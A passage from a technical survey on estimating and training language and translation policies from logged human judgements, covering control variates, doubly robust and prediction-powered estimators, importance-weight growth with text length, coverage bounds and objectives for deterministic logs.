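$$\hat V_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i - c\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i - \mathbb{E}[Y]\Big)$$

is still unbiased, because the expression in brackets is zero on average. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_c) = \frac{1}{n}\big(\mathrm{Var}(X) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big)$$

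Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) + 2c\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 0$, and so

$$c^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Lawrence and colleagues use this coefficient for machine translation. It reduces the variance to $\mathrm{Var}(X)(1-\rho^2)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

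The weight itself can serve as $Y$. In the example, the best coefficient $c$ is 0.94, which gives an estimate of 0.71 for all three logs. This precision is a coincidence that arises because the weight of B is exactly 1. In practice, the operator must also estimate $c$. The log without C gives an estimated coefficient of 0.7 and an estimated value of 0.60, which is still closer to the truth than the self-normalised estimate of 0.51.

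*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that this advantage holds generally for large logs. With bars denoting sample averages, the error of the self-normalised estimate is $(\bar X - V\bar w)/\bar w$. As the log grows, $\bar w$ approaches 1, and the error approaches $\bar X - V\bar w$, which is the error of the additive estimator with $c = V(\pi)$. Self-normalisation is therefore nearly the same as using $V(\pi)$ as the coefficient, which is usually not the best choice. In this example, $V(\pi)$ is 0.71, while the best coefficient is 0.94. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs, and the difference is negligible when the two policies are similar.

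### The doubly robust estimator

Subtracting $c$ times the weight amounts to guessing that every output has reward $c$ and weighting only the surprises. A reward model can make a separate guess for each output. The control variate is then $Y_i = w_i\,\hat r(x_i,y_i)$, and its mean is the direct method's estimate. With $c = 1$, this gives the doubly robust estimator:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

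In the example, the reward model's score is 0.1 too high for A, correct for B and 0.1 too low for C. The corrections for the three logs are +0.03, +0.08 and −0.02. Adding them to the direct method's estimate of 0.68 gives 0.71, 0.76 and 0.66. The weights are as uneven as before, but they now multiply errors of at most 0.1 instead of rewards of up to 0.9.

| Estimator | 6 A, 3 B, 1 C | 5 A, 3 B, 2 C | 7 A, 3 B |
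|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| IPS, weights capped at 3 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Direct method | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Doubly robust | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because its bias vanishes if either the propensities or the reward model is right. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[(1-\varrho)(\hat r - r)]$, where $\varrho$ is the ratio of an output's true propensity to its recorded one. This is the average product of the propensity error and the reward model's error. Suppose the operator recorded the propensity of C as 0.05 instead of 0.1, which doubles its weight to 10. Over many logs, IPS would average 1.16, an error of 0.45, and the doubly robust estimate would average 0.76, an error of 0.05.

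A poor reward model can still increase the variance. With $c = 1$, the variance falls only if $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ exceeds half of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so predictions that vary widely but are only weakly related to the rewards make the estimate worse than plain IPS. Choosing $c$ by the formula above avoids this, because $c$ shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative. Here the best value is 1.14, which would give 0.71 for all three logs.

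Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine classification datasets with between 4 and 26 classes. They hid the correct labels, simulated a logging policy that chose classes at random, and recorded only whether each choice was right. Over 500 repetitions, IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. The direct method had a much larger bias because its linear reward model fitted the data poorly. These conditions suit weighting, since a uniform choice among 26 classes never produces a weight above 26.

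The reward model should also be independent of the judgements used for the correction. A model fitted to the same ten judgements might reproduce them perfectly, leaving no errors to correct, and still be wrong about everything else. The usual solution is to split the log, fit the reward model on one part and compute the correction on the other, then swap the parts and average the two results. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that developers often compute the target policy from data, and requires that policy to be independent of the judgements used for the correction too.

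### Prediction-powered inference

Many evaluations now combine a few human judgements with a large number of scores from an automatic judge. The standard method for this, prediction-powered inference, is the doubly robust formula with all weights equal to 1:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

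The first term averages the judge's scores for $N$ outputs that people have not rated. The second adds the judge's average error on $n$ outputs that people have rated. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians had this formula by 1976, and that PPI++, a later version with an adjustable coefficient, corresponds to their regression estimator. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes PPI++ as a control variate method.

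According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when people have rated only a small fraction of the outputs, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the human ratings alone if twice the covariance between ratings and predictions exceeds the variance of the predictions. This is the same condition as for $c = 1$. The method also requires the rated and unrated outputs to come from the same distribution, as they do when the operator chooses at random which of the new system's outputs to have rated.

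A log from an older system does not meet that requirement. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if the judge's average error is the same for both systems. It replaces the equal weights with weights based on similarity of meaning.

In the example, the reward model's error differs between the systems. Most of the log consists of A, which the reward model overrates, so the unweighted correction lowers the estimate when it should raise it. The three logs give 0.63, 0.65 and 0.61, all further from 0.71 than the uncorrected 0.68. If people had judged ten of the new system's own outputs, say 2 A, 3 B and 5 C, the same formula would have given 0.71.

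### How much one logged judgement is worth

Raters disagree, so now suppose that judgements of the same output vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance formulas then give the number of judgements the example needs for a standard error of 0.02.

| Source of judgements | Estimator | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| New system | Prediction-powered inference | 115 |
| New system | Plain average | 200 |
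| Old system's log | Doubly robust | 350 |
| Old system's log | Self-normalised IPS | 540 |
| Old system's log | IPS | 4,400 |

Plain IPS needs about 22 logged judgements to replace one new judgement, while the doubly robust estimator needs fewer than two. A good reward model therefore reduces the number of judgements needed here far more than any adjustment of the weights, although the table does not count the judgements used to train it. A reward model also reduces the number of new judgements needed. Prediction-powered inference on the new system's outputs needs a third as many judgements as the doubly robust estimator.

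Some logged judgements also affect the estimate much more than others. In the log with one C, the judgement of C has half of the total weight. If its rater had given 0.7 instead of 0.9, the IPS estimate would have fallen by 0.1. The same change to a judgement of A would have moved it by less than 0.01. Rater disagreement adds variance in proportion to the square of the weight, so a second opinion on C removes 225 times as much variance as a second opinion on A. An operator who can pay for a few more ratings of logged outputs should therefore have the most heavily weighted ones judged again. When collecting new data, it is better to spread judgements over many inputs, but in a log the inputs and outputs are already fixed.

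### Logged rankings

So far, each logged output has had its own reward, but people often rank several outputs instead. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) adapts the estimators to that case. The logging policy draws an ordered list of $K$ answers from $L$ candidates, without repetition, and a person reorders the list by preference. The reward is 1 if the policy's first answer is also the person's favourite, and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is the probability of this match.

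This value is easy to interpret, but it does not measure absolute quality, because the policy's first answer is compared only with other answers from the same policy. If a system writes two answers of equal quality, its value is 0.5 whether both are good or both are bad.

The direct method, IPS and the doubly robust estimator can also be applied to lists instead of single outputs. The reward model extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers. It defines the probability that an answer is the favourite as the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the list.

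Lists make the importance weights more uneven. If the two systems in the running example each draw a pair, the list "C, then A" has a weight of 3 and the list "A, then C" a weight of 0.83. The person's preference between A and C does not depend on which came first, so Bhargava and colleagues ignore the order and weight the set. Their SetIPS estimator is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SetIPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\nu_\pi(S_i \mid x_i)}{\nu_\mu(S_i \mid x_i)}\,\pi(y_i^{*} \mid S_i, x_i)$$

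Here $\nu$ is a policy's probability of producing the set $S_i$ in any order, $y_i^{*}$ is the person's favourite, and the last factor is the probability that the target policy would have put that favourite first. The set of A and C has weight 1.5. If the person prefers C, ordinary IPS gives 3 or 0, depending on which of the two the old system listed first. SetIPS gives 1.5 × 0.62, or 0.92, in both cases.

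The 0.62 follows from how the policies draw their lists. Bhargava and colleagues use a simpler expression, the target probability of C divided by that of A and C together, which gives 0.71. The two expressions agree when people rank every candidate ($K = L$) but not always for shorter lists, so SetIPS is guaranteed to be unbiased only under that restriction or with the exact probability. When people do rank every candidate, both policies always produce the same set, so all the weights equal 1 and uneven weights are no longer a problem.

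In simulations with seven candidates and 3,000 logged lists, the doubly robust version of SetIPS had the smallest error when the reward model had the correct form. Ordinary IPS was worst when people ranked all seven candidates, which can appear in 5,040 orders. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made the direct method less accurate than the weighted estimators, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy.

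The researchers also used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven answers to each prompt from various language models. They computed each answer's probability under two other models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, then treated Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of the two. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two answers, and ordinary IPS was the least accurate at every length. The direct method did well for pairs because most of the match probabilities were close to 0.5, so a constant guess would also have done well. The test was easier than real use because they rescaled the probabilities to sum to one over the seven answers, whereas a deployed system chooses among all possible texts.

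### From estimator to training objective

To train a policy on a log, the learner treats the estimated value as a function of the policy's parameters $\theta$ and increases it step by step. For IPS, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is the REINFORCE update multiplied by the importance weight, which lets the learner reuse the same judgements for many updates. The formula assumes that the logging policy chose its outputs at random. Lawrence and colleagues use other objectives for deterministic logs.

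Estimation errors are a bigger problem in training than in evaluation. An operator who evaluates one policy can expect the estimator's typical error, but a learner that searches through millions of policies will find the ones whose values the estimator overestimates most. Swaminathan and Joachims give an extreme example in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Restated with rewards, and with 1,000 possible inputs and outputs, the right output for each input has a reward of 2 and every other output has a reward of 1. The logging policy chooses outputs uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/1,000. If no input occurs twice in the log, a policy that repeats the logged outputs has all its rewards multiplied by 1,000. Its estimated value is therefore at least 1,000, although no policy's true value can exceed 2.

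Propensity overfitting occurs when the learner exploits the weights instead of the rewards. Whether it favours or avoids logged outputs depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. With positive rewards, the learner gains by making logged outputs more probable, even bad ones. If the operator records positive losses instead and the learner minimises them, it does best by avoiding every logged output, since an output with no weight adds no loss. In the log of 7 A and 3 B, a policy that always writes C would have an estimated loss of zero, even if C were nonsense.

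*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* recommends a scale equivalent to rewards from 0 to 1, so that outputs missing from the log earn nothing and the estimate errs on the low side. Swaminathan and Joachims then prove a lower bound on the true value. In terms of rewards, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the class satisfies

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V_M(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)\,Q}{n}} - \frac{15\,M Q}{n-1}$$

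where $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted rewards. $Q$ grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable policies and of $1/\delta$. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Counterfactual risk minimisation chooses the policy with the best guarantee, so it maximises

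$$\hat V_M(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi_\theta)}{n}}$$

Swaminathan and Joachims tune the penalty $\lambda$ on held-out data. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and $\lambda$ is 1. A policy close to the old system has an estimated value of 0.60, and its weighted rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. A more distant policy has an estimated value of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 4. The penalised values are 0.58 and 0.52, so the learner chooses the policy closer to the old system. Zhu and colleagues need this kind of pessimism for their guarantee on learning from preferences.

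The researchers tested the principle on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled data, used it to label the training items, and gave the learner only the number of wrong labels. On the largest label set, with 22 possible labels, the logging policy made 3.4 errors per item. Training with clipped IPS reduced this to 2.8, and adding the variance penalty reduced it to 2.2. A learner trained on all the correct labels made 1.2 errors per item. The penalised method was significantly better than clipped IPS on all four datasets, though sometimes only by a small margin.

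Self-normalised IPS reduced the errors on the 22-label dataset further, to 2.1 per item. More importantly, its results no longer depended on the scale used to record the errors. When the researchers recorded them as positive losses, the original method made 17.3 errors per item, worse than random guessing, while the self-normalised one still made 2.1. The variance penalty still mattered on that dataset, because the self-normalised method made 3.6 errors per item without it.

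Training on logged rankings works in the same way. Bhargava and colleagues train a policy to maximise any one of their estimators minus a KL penalty for moving away from the logging policy. In simulations, their doubly robust set estimator came second to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They report only one training run for each of three problems, so more runs could easily change the order.

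More accurate estimators do not always train better policies. The IPS gradient contains the factor $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$, so a highly rated output has almost no influence if the current policy assigns it a very low probability. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) finds that when the number of possible outputs is very large, such optimisation difficulties limit learning more than errors in the estimated value do. On datasets with up to a million possible actions, simpler objectives based on weighted log-probabilities consistently outperformed sophisticated estimators.

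## Limits shown by theory: unseen outputs, long texts and logs without randomness

Importance weighting can only reweight the judgements in the log, so the logging policy $\mu$ must be able to produce every output that the target policy $\pi$ can produce. This is the support condition: for every input $x$, $\mu(y \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(y \mid x) > 0$.

### Outputs the log never contains

Suppose the old system in the three-output example never writes C. The IPS estimate then averages 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.26, however long the log is, because it counts C's reward as 0. C makes up half of what the new system writes, and its reward could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.76. More data from the old system would not narrow that range.

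It might seem enough for the old system to use every output often, on some input or other. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, prove that it is not. They take two equally common inputs, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The logging policy always picks the action with the same number as the input, and the target policy always picks the other one. The rewards follow one of two patterns:

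| Input | Action | In the log? | Reward, pattern 1 | Reward, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Never | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Never | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The target policy's value is 0 under the first pattern and 1 under the second, but both patterns produce the same log, with each action making up half of it. No estimator can be right in both cases, and one that returns 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in each.

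Langford and colleagues also show that a log without any randomness can meet the condition if the logging policy ignores the input, because the inputs that received a given action are then a fair sample of all inputs. A translation system's output has to depend on the sentence it translates, but an operator's schedule for switching between systems often ignores the input. If a service has rotated through several systems on such a schedule, its log is enough to evaluate any policy that chooses which of those systems should answer each input.

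*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) extends the idea to logs whose propensities nobody recorded. If a system always shows A on Monday and its replacement always shows B on Tuesday, the two days together look like one system that chose between A and B at random, provided that similar inputs arrive on both days. The method estimates the propensities from the log and raises any estimate below a threshold $\tau$ to $\tau$. If the propensities are otherwise correct, the estimated value is on average no higher than the true value, because the method undervalues rarely shown outputs. Errors in the propensities can distort the estimated value. For example, if the true propensity is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the output counts twice as much as it should. For text, the greater difficulty is that a new system mostly writes sentences that no earlier system wrote.

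A little deliberate randomness satisfies the support condition but may not help much. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the example of a system with 20 actions that picks one at random 10% of the time. Each action other than its usual choice has a propensity of 0.005, so if a target policy always chooses such an action, that action gets a weight of 200. If the target policy agrees with the old one on half the inputs and picks some other action on the rest, the effective sample size is 1% of the log. The paper recommends exploring the more promising alternatives more often than the others, which a language model already does when it samples its tokens.

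### How weights grow with length

Such a model gives some probability to every possible text, unless the operator restricts it to the likeliest tokens, so the support condition usually holds. The difficulty is that the importance weight of a text is a product with one factor per token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \rho_j, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}{\mu(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}$$

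Each token ratio $\rho_j$ averages 1 under the logging policy. Its mean square is $1 + \chi^2_j$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2_j$ measures how much the two systems differ in their choice of that token. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the ratios at different positions are independent, the mean squares multiply:

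$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1 + \chi^2_j)$$

Suppose the old system is evenly split between two words at every position, and the new one favours one of them by about 57% to 43%. The mean squared token ratio is then 1.02. Readers would hardly notice the difference, but its effect accumulates over a long text. The effective sample size is roughly the number of judgements divided by the mean squared weight.

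| Tokens | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 6,700 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 52 | 190 |
| 500 | 20,000 | Less than 1 |

At 500 tokens the weights still average 1, but a typical text has a weight of about 0.007. Only about six texts in a thousand have weights above 20, and together they account for roughly three-quarters of the total weight. The estimate therefore depends mainly on which of these rare texts are in the log.

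Real token ratios are not independent, but treating them as independent is a reasonable approximation. Zhang and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the accumulated weight while training a model, and its standard deviation grew with the square root of the number of tokens, as independence predicts. Token weights can differ from 1 even when the parameters are identical, and these differences also multiply across tokens. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that developers often use one program to generate text and another to train the model, and that the two can compute slightly different probabilities.

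### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a minimum standard error for weighted estimates. They first define a region $\mathcal{T}$ of texts typical of the target policy. A text belongs to it if its surprisal, the average negative log-probability of its tokens under the target policy, is no higher than that of 90% of the target policy's own texts. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the target policy's texts in this region, here 0.9, and $\beta$ the logging policy's share. Then

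$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\mathcal{T}}}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}} \times \sqrt{1 + \chi^2_{\mathcal{T}}}$$

The first factor is sampling noise, where $\sigma_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the smallest standard deviation of repeated judgements of any one text in the region. The second is the penalty for poor coverage, which is close to 1 if the old system often produced texts in the region and 9 if only 1% of its texts fell there. The third measures how differently the two systems distribute their texts within the region, and equals 1 if the distributions are the same.

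The proof takes three steps. The variance of a weighted reward is at least $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x,y)]$, the part due to disagreement about the same text. Dropping texts outside $\mathcal{T}$ cannot increase this term, and $\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x,y)$ is at least $\sigma_{\mathcal{T}}^2$ inside $\mathcal{T}$. The mean squared weight inside $\mathcal{T}$ is $(\alpha^2/\beta)(1+\chi^2_{\mathcal{T}})$.

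In the three-output example, we can take C alone as the region. The target policy produces C half the time and the logging policy produces it a tenth of the time, so $\alpha^2/\beta$ is 2.5. If judgements of the same output have a standard deviation of 0.2, reaching a standard error of 0.02 requires at least 250 logged judgements, and the doubly robust estimator needed 350. The bound also applies to that estimator's correction term, because no reward model can predict which rater will disagree.

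In the 500-token example, about 3% of the old system's texts fall in the region. Low coverage multiplies the variance by about 27, and the mismatch within the region multiplies it by about 740. With 5,000 judgements and the same rater disagreement, the standard error is at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of this error comes from the mismatch, so checking coverage alone is not enough. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on a log when $\beta$ is below 0.7. They gauge the mismatch by comparing an automatic judge's scores for the two systems, but systems can receive similar scores for very different texts.

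They also argue that coverage shrinks exponentially with length. To test this, they simulated texts of 25 to 400 tokens for which the weights were known exactly. When the systems differed moderately or greatly, coverage fell from above 0.8 to below 0.01 as the texts got longer, and the typical error of IPS rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. Scoring fresh outputs from the target system kept the error near 0.01 at every length. When the systems differed only slightly, coverage was still above 0.7 beyond 100 tokens.

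Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are among the logged outputs, so it can be high when coverage is poor, as in the ten-judgement log without C. The operator can detect the problem there from the low average weight, but not after rescaling the weights to average 1.

Smoothing the weights can mislead in a similar way. If an operator replaces every weight with 1, the effective sample size is 100% of the log, but the estimate is just the old system's average reward. Milder smoothing has the same effects to a lesser degree. In the benchmark that prompted the coverage bound, smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80% for systems that differed from the old one, but the estimates still ranked systems no better than chance. The bound does not strictly explain this result, because its proof requires exact weights. Smoothed weights can have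 a much lower variance than the bound allows, but they introduce a bias that neither the bound nor the effective sample size measures.

### Weighting texts, tokens and prefixes

Evaluation must weight whole texts because each reward belongs to a whole text. Training allows more choice because the gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term can have its own weight. The sequence ratio weights every term by the full product $\rho_1 \cdots \rho_m$. The token ratio weights the term for token $j$ by $\rho_j$ alone, and the cumulative ratio weights it by the product up to that token, $\rho_1 \cdots \rho_j$.

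A two-word text shows how these differ. The reward is 1 if both words are right and 0 otherwise. The old system picks the right word 10% of the time at each position, and the new one 50% of the time. The new system's value is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A small increase in the probability of either right word raises that value by half as much, because the other word is right half the time, so the true gradient is 0.5 at both positions. The sequence ratio estimates this gradient without bias.

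The token ratio corrects the choice of the current word but leaves the rest of the text as the old system wrote it. In the example, the old system gets the other word right only 10% of the time, so the estimated gradient is 0.1 at both positions. Han and Hu explain that this is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a surrogate objective, which adds up the gains from letting the new system choose one token at a time while the old system writes everything else. The old system's value is 0.01 and each single change adds 0.04, so the surrogate predicts 0.09 instead of the true value of 0.25. The surrogate is reliable only while the new system stays close to the old one, which becomes less likely the longer a developer trains on a fixed log.

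Zhang and colleagues prove that the cumulative ratio gives the true gradient if each term also uses the token's advantage, which is how much that token improves the expected reward when the target policy writes the rest of the text. A human judgement of a logged text does not measure this, because the old system wrote the rest. With rewards for whole texts, which they also use in their own training runs, the cumulative ratio gives 0.1 for the first word and 0.5 for the second, because it corrects for what came before each word but not for what follows.

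A fourth option is the length-normalised ratio, the $m$-th root of the full product. In the 500-token example it is about 0.99 for nearly every text, so it makes almost no correction.

| Ratio | Quantity estimated from whole-text rewards | Variance of the weight at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | True gradient | 20,000 |
| Cumulative | Gradient if the new system writes up to token $j$ and the old one finishes | 0.02 at the first token, 140 at the middle one, 20,000 at the last |
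| Token | Gradient of the surrogate | 0.02 |
| Length-normalised | No standard quantity | 0.00004 |

Developers usually clip the ratios as well. Clipping means that adding a constant to every reward can change the expected gradient, which it would not do with exact ratios, so the choice of rating scale can affect what the model learns. For sequence ratios, Han and Hu remove this effect by subtracting the average reward of several outputs for the same input, but most service logs do not contain several outputs per input. For token ratios, they subtract the average weighted gradient over the whole vocabulary at each position. This works with one output per input but requires the old system's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only the tokens it generated.

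### Objectives for deterministic logs

A system that always shows its top output has a propensity of 1 for that output and 0 for all others. The support condition then fails for any target policy that ever writes something else. Lawrence and colleagues nevertheless train on such logs, using three objectives. Write $\pi_i$ for the target policy's probability of the $i$-th logged output. Deterministic propensity matching (DPM) is IPS with every propensity set to 1:

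$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DPM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\pi_i$$

It counts only the reward the target policy would earn by repeating logged outputs, so with rewards of zero or more it is on average no higher than the true value. The reweighted form (DPM+R) divides by the total probability of the logged outputs, just as self-normalised IPS divides by the total weight:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DPM+R}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\pi_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

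The doubly controlled form adds a reward model $\hat r$:

$$\hat V_{c\mathrm{DC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r_i - c\,\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\,\bar\pi_i + c\sum_{y}\hat r(x_i,y)\,\pi(y \mid x_i)\Big], \qquad \bar\pi_i = \frac{\pi_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \pi_k}$$

The coefficient $c$ is either 1 or, as for other control variates, the value that minimises the variance.

*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that useless policies can achieve the best scores on the first two objectives. For example, a log might contain three different sentences whose translations earned rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.25.

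| Probabilities of the three logged outputs | DPM | DPM+R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 1 |

Their first theorem is that making every logged output certain maximises DPM. Each term $r_i\pi_i$ is at most $r_i$, because no probability can exceed 1. If $r_i$ is positive and $\pi_i$ is below 1, raising $\pi_i$ to 1 adds $r_i(1-\pi_i)/n$ to the objective, so the maximum requires a probability of 1 for every logged output with a positive reward, including the translation that earned 0.25. The same argument holds when each term is divided by a recorded propensity, so it also explains the propensity overfitting of IPS. The proof assumes that no input occurs twice with different outputs and that the model is flexible enough to memorise the log.

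The second theorem concerns DPM+R. The fractions $\pi_i/\sum_k\pi_k$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the objective is a weighted average of the logged rewards and cannot exceed the highest of them, $r_{\max}$. Any lower-rated output with a positive probability pulls the average below $r_{\max}$. The maximum therefore requires a probability of zero for every logged output rated below the top, which includes the translation that earned 0.9 as well as the bad one, and a positive probability for at least one top-rated output. A probability of 0.01 for that output gives the same objective value as 1, because it cancels out of the fraction.

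The derivative of DPM+R shows that the problem begins well before this extreme:

$$\frac{\partial \hat V_{\mathrm{DPM+R}}}{\partial \pi_i} = \frac{r_i - \hat V_{\mathrm{DPM+R}}}{\sum_k \pi_k}$$

Training favours a logged output only if its reward is above the current weighted average. Since a deterministic log usually has one output per input, this means comparing translations of different sentences. If the average is 0.7, a translation of a difficult sentence that earned 0.6 loses probability even if every alternative is worse. Lawrence and colleagues note that stopping training early, when performance on separate validation data is best, can prevent the extreme outcome. However, the objective does not determine which outputs receive the freed probability, so the new system may be worse than the old one.

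### What the reward model repairs

The last term of the doubly controlled objective assigns a value to outputs that are not in the log. Suppose the log contains "The train is falling out today" with a reward of 0.25, and the reward model predicts 0.8 for "The train is cancelled today" and 0.1 for "The train drops today". The objective favours moving probability to the correct translation and penalises moving it to the incorrect one. In simulation, this objective gained up to 2 BLEU points, while DPM+R gained less than 1.

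The cost is a heavy dependence on the reward model. In the simplest version, with $c = 1$ and no reweighting, the terms for one input add up to

$$r(x_i,y_i)\,\pi_i + \sum_{y \ne y_i}\hat r(x_i,y)\,\pi(y \mid x_i)$$

The human judgement replaces the model's prediction only for the logged output. The bias is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x_i)\,(\hat r - r)$ over all other outputs. The objective resembles the doubly robust estimator but lacks its protection against errors in the model's predictions, because no weight can correct for an output whose propensity is zero.

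Lawrence and colleagues trained their reward models on logged translations and tested them on held-out ones. On talks, the average prediction was within 0.7 BLEU points of the average true score, but the prediction for a single sentence was off by 15 points on average. On news, the figures were 0.2 and 11 points. Errors that cancel in an average can still mislead a learner, which must choose between translations of the same sentence. The tests also covered only outputs the old system preferred, on which a reward model is usually most accurate. Strehl and colleagues warn that a learner searching for the highest predicted reward may choose an output that is rare in the log, or absent from it, because of an error in its predicted reward.

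### Do varied inputs replace varied outputs?

Lawrence and colleagues suggest that deterministic logs contain some exploration. A translation system renders the same German phrase differently depending on the words around it, and the same English phrase appears in many translations. People therefore judge several renderings of a phrase over a whole log, even though they see only one translation of each sentence. This implicit-exploration argument replaces the support condition for whole texts with the weaker requirement that the log contain enough variation in the features the learner uses to predict rewards.

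The argument can fail, as in the two-input example, where the inputs vary and both actions are common but the action depends entirely on the input. A model that assigns each action the same reward for every input will estimate a reward of 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1. It then predicts a value of 0.5 for the target policy, whose true value is either 0 or 1. The same can happen with phrases. If a system writes "is falling out" only about trains and "is cancelled" only about flights, nobody can tell from the log whether low ratings for the train sentences are due to the phrase or to something else about those sentences.

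The argument therefore holds only if the system varies its wording for reasons unrelated to which wording is right, and if the quality of a phrase carries over from one sentence to another. A clumsy system may meet the first condition by accident, for example when an irrelevant neighbouring word changes its choice. A good translation system chooses words to suit the context, so its log contains less of this accidental variation.

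*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), which did not study text generation, compared algorithms that choose actions and learn from the rewards. It then used IPS on their logs to estimate the value of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The estimates were poor when the logs came from a greedy algorithm, which always takes the action it currently considers best, or from other algorithms that explore little. Logs with some uniform exploration gave better estimates, especially on larger datasets. A log that is good enough for learning a strong policy may still be unsuitable for evaluating an arbitrary one.

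The evidence is more favourable for learning. In the translation simulations, systems trained on randomised logs were hardly better than those trained on deterministic logs. The reward model cannot fully explain this, because DPM+R improved on the old system without one. Lawrence and colleagues did not analyse implicit exploration formally, and their comparison does not separate it from other explanations, such as the benefit of training on text from the new domain.

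## Simulation experiments: translation systems and artificial feedback

Theory does not settle how much these problems matter in practice. Researchers first studied the question in simulations, replacing human ratings with scores against hidden references, usually BLEU scores. Unlike the operator of a live service, they can use the references to score any other system on the same sentences, so they know the true value that an off-policy estimate should match.

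The usual task is domain adaptation. A system trained on one kind of text, such as parliamentary proceedings, translates another kind, such as public talks, and the goal is to improve its translations using only the scores. The unadapted system is the baseline, and a version tuned on the hidden references shows what full information could achieve.

These experiments date from 2017 to 2021. The earliest used statistical systems, which assemble a translation from stored phrases and rank the candidates by a weighted sum of features. Neural networks soon replaced these systems, and general-purpose language models now do much of the translation.

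### Evaluation errors larger than the difference between the systems

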